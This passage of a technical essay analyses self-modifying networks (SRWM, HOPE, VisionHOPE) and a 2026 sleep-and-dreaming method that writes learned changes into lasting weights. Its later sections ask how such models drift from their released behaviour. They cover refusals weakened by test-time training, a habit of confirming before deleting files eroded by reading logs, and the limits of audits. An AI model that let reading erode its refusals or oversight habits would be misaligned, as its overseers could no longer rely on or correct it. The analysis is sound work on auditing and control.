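The factor starts at 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.1. The update also raises the value, the learning rate and the retention number, so the next factor is 1.28 and the fifth is about 135.

The memory can still grow when the rates are capped. If the learning rate stays at 0.2 and the retention number at 0.9, the factor is 0.5 + 0.2 × value, which exceeds 1 whenever the value is above 2.5. The memory then grows because its target comes from reading the memory with a value larger than the key.

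An SRWM has more protection against large updates. Softmax makes the matrix's response to a key or a query a weighted average of its columns, so the target for a row lies between that row's smallest and largest entries. The sigmoid keeps the learning rate below 1. A single update therefore cannot move an entry in that row by more than the gap between those two values.

The gap itself can still widen, however. For example, consider a row (1, 0), a key of (0.75, 0.25) after softmax, a query close to (1, 0) and a learning rate close to 1. The response to the key is 0.75 and the target is 1, so the update adds 0.25 times the key to the row, which becomes about (1.19, 0.06). The gap has grown by 12.5%, the most possible in one update of a matrix with two columns. If the key, query and learning rate stayed the same for 20 updates, the gap would grow about tenfold. Softmax and the sigmoid therefore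 limit how fast the gap can grow, but they don't prevent growth. They were enough in the game experiments of Irie and colleagues, where the matrix that was never reset did best.

### VisionHOPE's step-size control

*VisionHOPE* uses plain matrices as its memories, which makes the problem easier to analyse. When a memory M takes its own reading of v as the target for k, the error is M k − M v, or M (k − v). HOPE's update then becomes a single multiplication:

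(21) M_new = M T, with T = α I − η k ⊗ k − η (k − v) ⊗ k

Here α is the retention number and η is the learning rate. The same T multiplies all five memories, which also generate the next T. If T can stretch a vector, the memories may grow.

The researchers split T into two parts and limit each. The retained part, α I − η k ⊗ k, keeps some of the old memory. The injection, −η (k − v) ⊗ k, comes from the self-generated target. For each token, the program does the following:

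1. Scale the key to a length of at most 1, and measure the length of k − v.
2. Divide 1 − α by that length to get a limit L for the learning rate.
3. Replace η with L × (1 − e^(−η/L)), which is always below L.
4. If the result exceeds 2α divided by the squared length of k, reduce it to that number.

In the one-number example, the key is 1 and the value is 3, so k − v has a length of 2 and L is 0.1 / 2 = 0.05. The learning rate drops from 0.2 to 0.049. This lowers the factor T from 1.1 to 0.949, so the main memory moves from 4 to 3.8 instead of 4.4. A small learning rate such as 0.005 barely changes, becoming 0.0048.

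The formula ties writing to forgetting. A memory that keeps nearly everything, with α close to 1, can make only small self-generated writes.

### What the proof covers

The proof bounds each part separately. The retained part multiplies a vector along k by α − η × the squared length of k, and step 4 keeps this factor between −α and α. In directions perpendicular to k, the factor is α, so the retained part stretches no vector by more than a factor of α. The injection stretches a vector by at most η times the length of k − v times the length of k, which steps 1 to 3 keep below 1 − α. Together the two parts stretch a vector by less than α + (1 − α) = 1, so an update never makes a memory larger, however long the sequence.

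Chunking complicates this, because the targets within a chunk come from the memory at the chunk's start. In a chunk of two tokens with retention numbers of 0.9 and 0.8, the old memory contributes at most 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its size. The first write adds at most 0.1, which the second step shrinks to 0.08, and the second write adds at most 0.2. These bounds sum to 1, as they do for any number of tokens.

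The proof assumes matrix memories, a squared-error objective, keys of length at most 1 and retention numbers below 1. The guarantee therefore does not cover the original HOPE, which uses two-layer networks as memories. It also does not cover the CMS, which VisionHOPE leaves out. To allow for rounding error, the program sets both limits slightly lower than the mathematics requires.

The algebra also shows that this kind of self-modification is limited. The same matrices multiply all five memories, so each memory always equals its starting matrix times one shared matrix that changes as the model processes its input. The network could therefore be written as five frozen matrices whose input first passes through a single changing one. This is a concrete case of Kirsch and Schmidhuber's argument that a network with frozen weights and a memory can imitate a self-referential one.

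### Results on images

VisionHOPE reads an image as a sequence of patches in four directions, with separate memories for each direction. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs, the main versions reached 84.1%, 85.2% and 85.6% accuracy with 27, 53 and 91 million weights. The best rivals of similar size scored 84.1%, 85.0% and 85.5%. An extra training method added 0.4 to 0.5 points to VisionHOPE's scores, which is more than any of these leads, but at least two of the rival families used it too. A simpler version that keeps the same resolution throughout led its rivals by 0.4 to 0.7 points. VisionHOPE was also best or tied for best at finding objects in photographs and labelling every pixel.

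The researchers ran their ablations on the simpler version with 22 million weights:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 82.3% |
| Key and value memories frozen within each image | 81.9% |
| Learning-rate and retention memories frozen within each image | 82.0% |
| All four frozen within each image | 81.7% |
| No smooth limit on the learning rate (step 3) | Diverged |
| Hard cut-off at L in place of the smooth limit | 81.8% |
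| No second limit (step 4) | 82.3% |
| One reading direction instead of four | 81.6% |

The fourth row reports a test that HOPE's own ablations lack. With everything frozen except the content memory, the model lost 0.6 points, slightly less than it lost by reading in one direction instead of four, so self-modification helped modestly here.

Without the smooth limit, training broke down almost at once. With the hard cut-off, the learning-rate memory output a value above L in 49.7% of updates, so the network had not learned to stay within safe steps by itself. The second limit, which completes the proof, took effect in only 0.0044% of updates and made no difference to accuracy.

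### Bounded weights and changed behaviour

The researchers call their updates "non-expansive", but their proof shows only that each memory's size cannot grow. Mathematicians often use that word for a rule that never moves two states further apart, so that a small disturbance stays small. Here T depends on the memories, so two nearly identical copies can compute different updates. In a one-number version, suppose one copy's key memory holds 0.01 and the other's holds −0.01. Scaling the keys turns these into about 1 and −1, so the two copies write under opposite keys from then on.

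Even a guarantee about differences would not protect a goal. Suppose a memory receives (1, 0) for a harmless request and (0, 1) for a harmful one, and the rest of the model answers when the memory outputs (1, 0) and refuses when it outputs (0, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the right instruction each time, while the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) reverses both instructions. The two matrices have the same norm, so any bound on the norm that allows the first also allows the second. It also allows a memory that has faded to zero and gives no instruction.

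VisionHOPE resets its memories to their trained values for each image, so any such change lasts for only one image. A system meant to keep what it learns would not have this reset.

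## 2026: Moving a model's own changes into its lasting weights

Resets limit how far a network can change itself. VisionHOPE restores its memories after every image, and the 1993 network lost its changes at the end of each sequence. Suppose a weight starts at 4 and each conversation raises it by 0.01. If the program resets the weight after every conversation, it never exceeds 4.01, but if the model keeps every increase, it reaches 14 after 1,000 conversations.

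The same reset also stops a model from learning anything permanently. Behrouz and Mirrokni compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) address this with a model that alternates between waking and sleep phases. While awake, the model reads new material and stores it in fast components. During sleep, it moves that material into slower weights and practises on text it has written itself.

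Several unrelated methods have similar names. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Is 'Dreaming' To Cure Its Digital Amnesia*, ChatGPT's "dreaming" reviews closed chats and updates a written profile that users can read and delete from. Turing Post describes another 2026 paper on sleep, whose method gives a model extra passes over recent text before clearing that text. Of these, only Google's method writes what the model has learned into its long-term weights.

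### Consolidation

HOPE already passes some information from faster to slower blocks while it reads, but the blocks have fixed capacity, so this only postpones forgetting. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the slower one must absorb ten transfers between its own updates.

They solve this by giving each transfer its own weights. Every block is a mixture of experts, a group of small networks with a router that chooses which ones handle each input. For each transfer, the program switches on one new expert in the slower block. The expert is low-rank, meaning it replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million entries, but a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table have 16,000 in total.

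The program consolidates a block just before that block's scheduled update:

1. It computes the fast block's new weights from the gradients collected since the last update, but does not install them yet.
2. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the fast block's new weights and the new expert in the slower block, but lacks the temporary experts that the fast block gained in earlier sleeps.
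3. It trains the new expert until the student's output resembles the teacher's. All the student's other weights stay frozen.
4. It installs the fast block's new weights, resets that block's temporary experts and puts the new expert into use.

The new expert therefore stores whatever the update and the reset would otherwise have erased. The fast block can reuse its temporary experts, but the slowest block has no slower block to take over its contents, so its experts can only accumulate. In practice, the network contains all its experts from the start and the program hides the unused ones, so the supply is limited. The paper gives no rule for what happens when it runs out.

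### The losses in consolidation

The model receives little or no outside data during sleep, so the teacher writes the training text. The first loss comes from Generalized Knowledge Distillation, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues published in 2024. It measures how far the student's probabilities for the next word diverge from the teacher's, partly on the teacher's text and partly on the student's own:

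(22) loss = (1 − b) × divergence on the teacher's text + b × divergence on the student's text

Here b is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure, is the sum over all words of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the student's probability. If the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It falls to zero when the student also gives 0.8 and 0.2.

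Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained only in this way had the knowledge but made poor use of it. They therefore added reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely when it earns a reward. The student sees the beginning of a text that the teacher wrote, continues it, and earns

(23) reward = c × meaning + (1 − c) × wording

The meaning score is 1 if a separate, frozen model judges that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 otherwise. The wording score is 1 minus the ratio of the number of single-word edits needed to turn one continuation into the other to the length of the longer one. It is 0 if the number of edits exceeds a set threshold.

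Suppose the teacher wrote "the key is under the mat" and the student writes "the key lies under the mat". One word in six differs, so the wording score is 0.83. The meaning score is 1, and with c = 0.5 the reward is about 0.92. If the student writes "the key is on the mat", the wording score is the same, but the meaning score is 0 and the reward falls to 0.42.

Training then maximises a combination of the reward and the divergence:

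(24) score = (1 − a) × reward − a × divergence

People wrote all three formulas and chose a, b, c and the threshold. But each formula measures the student against the teacher's behaviour, and the teacher is the model itself after its latest waking phase. If the model picked up a false belief or a bad habit while awake, consolidation will preserve it as faithfully as a correct fact.

### Dreaming

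The second stage builds on SEAL, a method from MIT in which, as MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains, a model writes synthetic data about new material and learns from it. Each round starts with a context, such as a passage to learn, and a measure of success, such as accuracy on questions about it. The round then proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes several texts about the context, which the researchers call dreams. In every block, the router adds one expert at random, so that unrelated knowledge gets mixed in.
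2. The program scores each dream by the gradient it would produce in training. It keeps the dreams with the highest scores and a few random ones for variety.
3. For each remaining dream, it trains a separate copy of the model on that dream.
4. It tests the copy. The dream earns a reward of 1 if the copy does better than the original, and 0 otherwise.
5. It uses these rewards to train the model to write more useful dreams, with ReST-EM, an existing reinforcement learning method that trains a model on its own successful outputs.

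A gradient has one number for every weight, and the paper does not explain how these numbers become a single score. If the score is the gradient's overall size, the filter favours whatever the model currently predicts badly. In the one-weight network, with w = 1 and an input of 2, a right answer of 6 gives a gradient of −16. A right answer of 2.5 gives only −2, and a misprinted answer of 60 gives −232, so the misprint would score highest.

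On this reading, the filter may disfavour facts on which many sources agree, although Search Engine Journal predicts the opposite. The test in step 4 has to catch the errors, which it can do only if the questions cover them.

### Translation and long texts

The researchers reused the Kalamang and Manchu translation test from *Nested Learning* and got similar results. Each added consolidation stage helped the sleeping model keep more of what it had learned, while an attention-only model forgot most of it. Ordinary fine-tuning and Cartridges, a method that compresses a long text into a small learned memory, each did worse than the attention-only model on at least one language.

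On BABILong, the sleeping model scored almost perfectly at 10 million tokens. The score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights that looked up relevant passages declined as the text grew. Behrouz and colleagues attribute the sleeping model's result to consolidation and self-improvement during sleep.

That explanation is doubtful, because HOPE and HOPE-Attention had already achieved much the same results without a sleep phase. Neither test in the new paper includes a version without sleep. Plain HOPE is a baseline only in the tests of classifying short texts, where the researchers report that sleep improved the results.

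The new paper reports one result that supports the theory behind HOPE. On long documents, performance fell when the slowest block updated more often, whereas *Nested Learning* had apparently found a slight gain.

### Learning from passages

The strongest evidence for dreaming comes from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions. The model studied the passages and then answered without seeing them. In one setting it learned a single passage at a time. In the other it learned 200 passages in one training run, with five dreams for each, and answered 974 questions:

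| Version | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the passages, no dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep without gradient-based selection | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Sleep without the random expert | 48.0% | 44.7% |

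Without dreaming, the system scored only about four points above the base model. Dreaming added another 10 to 13 points, but SEAL already provided most of that gain. On 200 passages, the system beat SEAL by 3 points, or about 29 questions, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs. Going from one passage to 200 lowered SEAL's score by 3.5 points and the four-level system's by 2.7, which is weak evidence that sleep protects much better against interference.

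A test on abstract visual puzzles, with a model of about 1 billion weights, was smaller still. It used eight puzzles, with five dreams for each. Sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, a difference of three successful dreams out of 40. The researchers had removed puzzles that were unsolvable under standard settings.

### Mathematics

The mathematics experiments tested only consolidation. The next table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on three sets of competition problems, averaged over 16 attempts. GRPO is a widely used form of reinforcement learning. OPSD is another form of self-distillation, in which only the teacher sees a checked solution.

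| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Sleep without new experts | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |
| OPSD with new experts | 77.9 | 68.2 | 45.9 |
| Sleep without the imitation reward | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| OPSD | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | 76.4 | 68.1 | 44.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.5 | 66.4 | 43.7 |
| Base model | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |

Sleep did best on all three sets, and also with a smaller model of 1.7 billion weights, but the margins are thin. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. On the 2024 and 2025 sets, sleep's lead over each rival method was smaller than that, except for its lead over fine-tuning in 2024. These tests show consolidation working as a training method for reasoning, which is different from a deployed model keeping what it has learned in use.

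Ordinary fine-tuning was four times as efficient for the same number of training steps, but it needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to match sleep's scores. These figures are relative, and the paper does not report how much time or compute a single sleep phase takes.

### When the model writes its own training data

A model that learns from its own text can repeat its own errors. Behrouz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, in which self-distillation made mathematical models express less uncertainty and lowered their performance on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%. Other researchers found that training collapsed after many rounds of self-distillation. Behrouz and colleagues expect their design to be safer because it stores new knowledge in separate experts before dreaming changes the model further. This is plausible, but their longest reported dreaming experiment is the single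 run with 200 passages.

The dreaming stage has a safeguard that consolidation lacks, an outside test that determines which dreams are rewarded. But the test misses errors that its questions don't cover. For example, a passage might give a bridge's opening year and length, and a dream might repeat the year correctly but get the length wrong. If the questions cover only the year, the trained copy's score improves and the dream is rewarded. The model then learns the wrong length and learns to write more dreams of that kind.

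Krueger and colleagues worried that an outer loop might accidentally teach a learner to influence its own future data. Here the researchers directly reward the model for writing text that usefully changes the successor trained on it. Whether that stays harmless depends on who supplies the measure of success. People supplied it in the experiments, but a model learning from users' conversations would need another source. If that model wrote the questions used to measure success as well as the dreams, no outside check would remain.

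### Fixed rules, changing contents

Search Engine Journal disputes the viral reading, citing the Google Research post. According to the journal, the post describes a method limited to a fixed architecture and human-defined training rules. The article concludes that nothing modifies itself without supervision.

The description of the method matches the paper. The hidden experts exist from the start, people wrote the losses and the schedule, and the component that judges meaning stays frozen. The model cannot add a new kind of expert or rewrite its reward formula. But the conclusion goes too far. Behrouz and colleagues describe dreaming as taking place "without human supervision", because nobody checks the individual texts. The rules for learning from a dream are fixed, but the model generates each dream with its current weights, and training on that dream changes the weights used to generate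 the next one.

Fixed rules also don't make a change easy to undo. A user can delete a line from ChatGPT's memory summary, and a developer can restore an entire model from a saved copy, but restoring it loses everything the model has learned since. According to Search Engine Journal, removing one false fact from the weights without damaging the rest is still an open research problem. Early on, an engineer might be able to switch off the expert that holds the fact, but that expert also makes up for other knowledge the fast block lost in its update. Once the slower block passes its contents on, the fact no longer has its own expert to switch off.

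## Which levels keep a fixed objective, and what adding levels does to it

To remove a bad change from a model's weights, someone first has to notice that it is bad, which requires something to compare the model with. An auditable objective would serve, meaning one that is written down, in force during use and able to predict behaviour. Nearly every part of a self-changing network has a written objective, but the other two conditions are harder to meet.

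### Every part has a loss

The table applies the three conditions to each part of the designs. For the CMS it uses the schedule with update intervals of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

| Part | What changes it | How often | Loss written down | In force during use? | Does it predict behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRWM | Its own keys, targets and learning rates | Every step | Distance between its responses to its key and to its query | Yes | No, because the target need not be right |
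| HOPE's self-modifying memories | Keys, values, learning rates and retention numbers that the same memories produce | Once per chunk | Squared distance between the output for a key and a target the memory computes | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Fastest CMS block | Gradient of the next-token loss | Every 512 tokens | Error in predicting the next token | Yes | Only for someone who knows the text, and later updates soon overlay each change |
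| Middle CMS block | The same | Every 1,024 tokens | The same | Yes | Only for someone who knows the text |
| Slowest CMS block | The same | Every 2,048 tokens | The same | Yes | Only for someone who knows the text, but its changes last longest |
| Pretraining level (starting weights and other slow weights) | Gradient descent on the training texts | Never after release | Error in predicting the training texts | No | Roughly, on text like the training texts |
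| Sleep, consolidation | Training a new expert to imitate the model as it was just before | Before a block's scheduled update | Divergence from the teacher, with a reward for matching its text | During sleep | It predicts a close copy of the latest model, whatever that model does |
| Sleep, dreaming | Training on self-written texts that helped a copy of the model | During sleep | Reward of 1 if the trained copy scores better on a test | During sleep, if someone supplies the test | Only for what the test covers |

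Any rule that adds a change to a matrix is a gradient step on some loss, so little follows from every row having a loss. The rows differ in whether the loss gets its target from outside the model, as in the CMS blocks, or from the model itself.

Irie and colleagues contrast their design with MAML, a 2017 method that trains only a network's starting weights and leaves all later learning to ordinary gradient descent. Anyone who has the new task can identify the loss that a MAML network will reduce. In an SRWM, the starting weights also encode the procedure for changing them, so the written loss leaves out most of what determines how the network will learn.

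The "Never" in the pretraining row depends on a decision that developers could reverse. *Nested Learning* treats pretraining as one level among several, with the whole training set as its context, and the end of pretraining as a choice to stop updating that level. Behrouz and colleagues go further and argue that a continual learner has no separate training and test time. If a developer kept updating the pretraining level, its loss would also apply during use, but to whatever new text the developer fed in.

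*Nested Learning* defines memory as any change that an input causes in the network, and learning as acquiring "effective and useful memory". This definition of learning requires a criterion for usefulness, but the inner loss in the SRWM and in HOPE's memories does not measure usefulness.

### A falling error and a worsening answer

The six-row SRWM from the worked example shows how a readable inner loss can mislead. It receives the same input every time, and here the key equals the input, so the matrix's response to the key is also its output.

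At the first showing, the output is 0.75 and the matrix computes a target of 0.25, so the inner error, the distance between the two, is 0.50. The update moves the output to 0.59, which is 0.34 from that target. If the right answer is 1, the same update raises the task error from 0.25 to 0.41.

By the next showing, the matrix has also computed a new target, so its current inner error is a little larger than 0.34. The next table follows the current inner error over more showings, with the task error for two possible right answers:

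| Showing | Output | Current target | Inner error | Task error if the answer is 1 | Task error if the answer is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Third | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| After many | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Each showing multiplies the inner error by 1 minus a quarter of the learning rate. The first learning rate is 0.5, so the first showing multiplies the error by 0.875, reducing it from 0.50 to 0.44. The learning rate only rises after that, so the inner error shrinks towards zero. The output comes within 0.01 of −0.5 after about twenty showings. By then both entries in the output row are −0.5, so the matrix gives the same response to its key and its query, and the output stops changing.

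A plot of the inner error alone would show the learner converging smoothly. It would look the same whatever the right answer was, because the update doesn't use the right answer.

In HOPE, the inner error can also rise when an update moves a memory toward its old target, because the target moves too. In the one-number example, the main memory holds 4 and its target is 12, a distance of 8. The update raises the memory to 4.4, which is 7.6 from the old target. But the value also rises to 3.3, so the new target is 4.4 × 3.3 = 14.5 and the distance is about 10. The inner error is therefore an unreliable sign of success or failure, whichever way it moves.

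Nobody trained either of these toy networks. Training uses the outer loop to find starting weights whose self-generated targets help with the task, and in the published experiments it found some. In the test where images switch from handwritten characters to colour photographs, the SRWM classified the first photograph of each class correctly 20.9% of the time, about chance with five classes. Its accuracy rose to 46.0% on the second photograph and 58.0% on the tenth, so its changes to itself were clearly helping. Irie and colleagues could measure this because they had labelled photographs, and an auditor would need them too.

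The problem affects every memory that learns from a local error. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) addresses models whose memory learns to reduce the error in returning a value for a key, although what matters is whether the stored material helps later. During the last stage of training, it adds questions that depend on the memory's later use, and their gradients train the slow weights to build a more useful memory. When the model runs on the benchmarks, the memory learns without these questions and answers, so the method improves the outer loop's objective but not the running model's.

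### A fixed formula and changing text

The loss in the CMS blocks is much better for an auditor. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Its formula never changes, it still applies while the model is in use, and its target comes from outside the model. What the model learns from it depends entirely on the text.

Suppose a model that manages files asks for confirmation before deleting one, with a probability of 0.90. Let a single number z control this probability through the sigmoid function, so z starts at about 2.2, and let the learning rate be 1. The model now reads logs in which some other assistant deletes files at once. The gradient of the loss with respect to z is the current probability of asking, so each log lowers z by that amount:

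| Logs read | z | Probability of asking first | Loss on the next such log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The loss falls by almost three quarters, as intended, but the model loses its habit of asking first, which its developers wanted. The same formula would have strengthened the habit if the logs had shown an assistant that asks first. Three logs would not have this effect on a real model, which has billions of weights and much smaller learning rates, but the change would be in the same direction.

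An auditor can predict from the formula that the model will move towards whatever text it reads, but needs that text to predict how the model will behave. In a deployed system, the text comes from users, retrieved documents and web pages, and the developer may not keep a copy.

Some of the text may also be the model's own. At a probability of 0.90, the model writes about 90 confirmations in 100 replies, each of which would raise z by 0.1, and 10 immediate deletions, each of which would lower it by 0.9. These changes cancel out, as they would at 0.47 or any other probability. Training on its own output therefore doesn't change z on average, and nothing pulls the probability back to 0.90 once it has drifted.

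### The argument that more levels weaken the original goal

None of these networks holds a goal that anyone can read, so the "original goal" here means what the model reliably did, or declined to do, at release. The argument that extra levels put it at risk has three premises:

1. Outer training tests the update rules only over short streams.
2. Slower levels absorb what faster levels produce.
3. No level checks a change against the original goal.

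If all three hold, a change that begins in a fast level can reach the lasting weights with nothing to stop it, and each added level is another place where such a change can persist.

There is good evidence that training horizons are short. Training traced the game-playing SRWM's updates over at most 50 steps, and networks trained to remember two or three tasks had trouble by the fourth. But that SRWM benefited from changes that lasted far longer than 50 steps, so update rules trained on short streams sometimes work on long ones. A short training horizon therefore means that nobody knows how a system will behave beyond it, not that the system will go wrong.

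Slower levels are designed to absorb the output of faster ones. In the CMS, if a fast block changes how it represents a word, the next block learns from the changed version, so consolidation copies the change into the slower block.

Slower blocks can hide a drift by absorbing it from faster ones. Suppose a fast block picks up a shift of 1 in each interval, then a middle block copies half of it and the fast block resets. Every two intervals, the middle block reaches a shift of 1, passes half of that to the slowest block, and resets too. Neither of the two faster blocks ever holds a shift larger than 1, but after 800 intervals the slowest block holds a shift of 200. If the fast block were the only level and still reset after each interval, the shift would never exceed 1.

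These numbers assume that every shift goes in the same direction. If each were equally likely to go either way, the slowest block would typically end up only about 7 from where it started. A steady push therefore moves it much farther than random shifts do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's hypothetical coding assistant gets a steady push, because the users who object to its refusals usually have a good reason.

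The success-story algorithm could undo a change and the Gödel machine could refuse one, but the modern designs have no such rule. The SRWM and HOPE's memories apply every update they compute, and the CMS blocks fit whatever text they receive. Dreaming tests only whether the model learned the new material. Consolidation compares the model with its own state a moment earlier, so small differences can pile up. Suppose each sleep changes the model's answer to 1% of questions, chosen at random, and never changes one back. Every student then agrees with its teacher on 99% of questions, but after 100 sleeps the model agrees with the released version on only about 37%.

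The three premises support the claim that a passing change can become permanent. To conclude that more levels make this worse, the argument needs a further premise, that an added level brings new ways to change and nothing that resists change. That depends on the level:

- Converting a Transformer's frozen feedforward blocks into a CMS makes weights changeable that used to be fixed. The model loses its most stable part, and the argument applies in full.
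- Putting a slower block behind a faster one that already changes may help the model to keep older behaviour. In the translation test, each added level preserved more of the first language.
- Adding an optimiser that tunes the step size of the one below it, as in a stack of optimisers, leaves the loss as it was.

The number of levels is therefore a poor measure of the risk. Better measures are what the slowest changeable part learns from and how much of the original model it cannot change. The translation result is encouraging because a design that retains vocabulary may also retain trained habits, though it would retain a recently learned bad habit just as well.

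### What might limit the drift

Designers can keep some weights frozen. *Titans* includes a persistent memory, a set of trained parameters that encode knowledge about the task and do not depend on the input. Di Nepi and colleagues describe these as extra tokens placed in front of every sequence. The SRWM networks do not change their image-encoding layers or feedforward blocks. Frozen parts give an outsider something fixed to inspect, but their effect still depends on the parts around them. If a frozen weight of 2 multiplies a changeable weight of 1, the result is 2. If the changeable weight drifts to −1, the result is −2, and inspecting the frozen weight would not reveal the change. Freezing the slowest CMS block would protect more, because changes become lasting through that block, but it would also make it much harder for the model to learn anything permanently.

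For most published systems, resets are the best answer to the argument, because they stop changes from accumulating across contexts. This protection weakens as contexts grow. In a 10-million-token context, a block that updates every 2,048 tokens does so about 4,880 times before any reset. The sleep method deliberately gives up this protection to carry learning past the reset.

Limiting the size of each step, even as carefully as VisionHOPE does, restricts how fast a model changes but not how far. If the slowest block can move by at most 0.01 per update, it can still move by 4.88 over the 488 updates in a million tokens. A cap on the total distance from the released weights would limit the drift itself. Penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks works on a similar principle, but that method did worse than HOPE-Attention. Setting the slowest block's update interval involves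 the same trade-off. *Nested Learning* expects a block that updates more often to give the model a "weaker but more adaptive" long-term memory.

Hand-written schedules help an auditor a little. Because people chose the intervals, an outsider knows in advance that the CMS will change at tokens 512, 1,024 and so on, and can plan tests around those updates. The auditor can also see from the schedule that the danger is greatest at tokens 2,048 and 4,096, when all three blocks update together. Behrouz and colleagues note that catastrophic forgetting can happen when the update periods coincide, because no block then keeps an older version.

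The most interesting reply is that all of this resembles ordinary in-context learning. A frozen Transformer behaves differently after reading a long document, and few people conclude that it has lost its goal. *Nested Learning* treats fast-memory updates as in-context learning in which the model compresses the context into weights instead of storing it word for word. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's argument that a frozen network with a memory can imitate a self-referential one also supports this reply. On this view, the whole system is one fixed function from everything it has read to its next output, and testers already know how to vary what a model reads.

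The likeness is real but less reassuring than it seems, for two reasons. First, an ordinary Transformer's history is no longer than its context window, and a tester can read the text that caused an odd answer. A memory that never resets has no such limit on its history, and it stores numbers instead of the text. Second, the comparison also covers pretraining, which *Nested Learning* describes as in-context learning with an extremely long context. Since pretraining gives a model its habits, reading enough text later can presumably also remove them.

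### Has anyone tested it?

A direct test would have a trained SRWM, Titans or HOPE model read a long stream of ordinary material, then compare its refusals, honesty and instruction-following with those of the released version. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The main experiments on these designs measure accuracy, perplexity, recall and game scores.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary Transformers. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that updating a model only on the user's prompt made several smaller open models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and hardly affected the larger ones. The result fits the file-deletion example, since a loss that only rewards predicting text changed a behavior it doesn't measure. It doesn't transfer directly to HOPE, because an outer loop prepared HOPE's memories and blocks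 for being updated. The experiments also restored the original weights after every answer, so they don't show whether the effect would build up over time.

### Checking a model that keeps changing

In the simplest check, a frozen snapshot, the auditor copies the model, stops all updates in the copy, and runs the usual tests. A faithful copy has to contain more than the ordinary weights. *Nested Learning* argues that a model's parameters also include the optimiser's momentum and the contents of any memory, because these influence what the model does next.

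The CMS also stores gradients it has not yet applied. Testing only the weights at token 2,047 would miss the update that is about to change the slowest block. Testing just after each scheduled update avoids this.

Testing can also change the model. If updates stay on, the model can learn from every test question, so its answer to question 50 depends on the previous 49. The auditor can prevent this by restoring the copy before each question, but a single question may be too short to trigger an update, so the test shows mostly how the model behaves and little about how it learns. Testing a snapshot also can't show how the model will have changed after next month's conversations.

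Auditors can replay inputs to detect change over time, most simply by putting the same questions to the released model and the current one and comparing the answers. Antonelli and colleagues propose such a check for companies that offer test-time training. The company keeps a private set of harmful texts and measures the model's perplexity on it before and after an update. If perplexity falls too far, meaning the update has made such text more likely, the company flags the request. In their experiments, the check caught the simple attacks they tested with few false alarms, but they doubt it would withstand attackers who know about it and design around it.

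A model that has overfitted to a single prompt can produce broken text, and Antonelli and colleagues found that automatic judges sometimes scored it as harmful. Without a separate validity check, the judges overstated the failure rate by up to 13 percentage points. An audit of a self-updating model therefore has to distinguish a model whose behavior has changed from one that no longer produces coherent text.

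A more ambitious replay feeds the model's entire log to a fresh copy of the released version. The update equations of an SRWM contain no randomness, so the copy should end up with the same weights, apart from rounding. The auditor can then replay only parts of the log. If one of 1,000 conversations taught the model something false, replaying half of the log shows which half contains that conversation, and about ten rounds of halving will find it. The method fails when no single conversation caused the change. If a thousand polite objections each made the model slightly more compliant, replaying any half of the log will produce about half of the effect.

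Replay also requires the full log, which may contain private conversations, and a complete description of the system. Di Nepi and colleagues found the results of *Titans* hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices open. One unofficial version of HOPE lets texts processed together share a fast memory, so a replay would have to group the texts the same way.

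An auditor can find out which part of the finished model is responsible for a change by freezing one level at a time, replaying the same stream, and looking for changes in particular behaviours. The ablations of HOPE and VisionHOPE are similar, but they compare the average scores of separately configured versions.

The results are hard to interpret when levels depend on each other. Suppose the output is the product of two weights that both start at 1 and drift to 1.5 during use. The output rises from 1 to 2.25, but only to 1.5 if either weight is frozen. Freezing each one therefore appears to remove 0.75 of the change, and the two effects add up to 1.5 although the total change was only 1.25. Drifts can also cancel. If both weights went from 1 to −1, the output would still be 1, but freezing either one would produce −1, which the running model never gives. Freezing every combination of levels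 would resolve such cases, but eight levels have 256 combinations.

All of these checks happen after an update is installed. An earlier check would fit naturally into the sleep method, just before it installs a block's new weights and the new expert. A program could put a fixed set of questions to the student, compare its answers with those of the released model, and discard the update if too many differed. The procedure Behrouz and colleagues describe doesn't include such a check.

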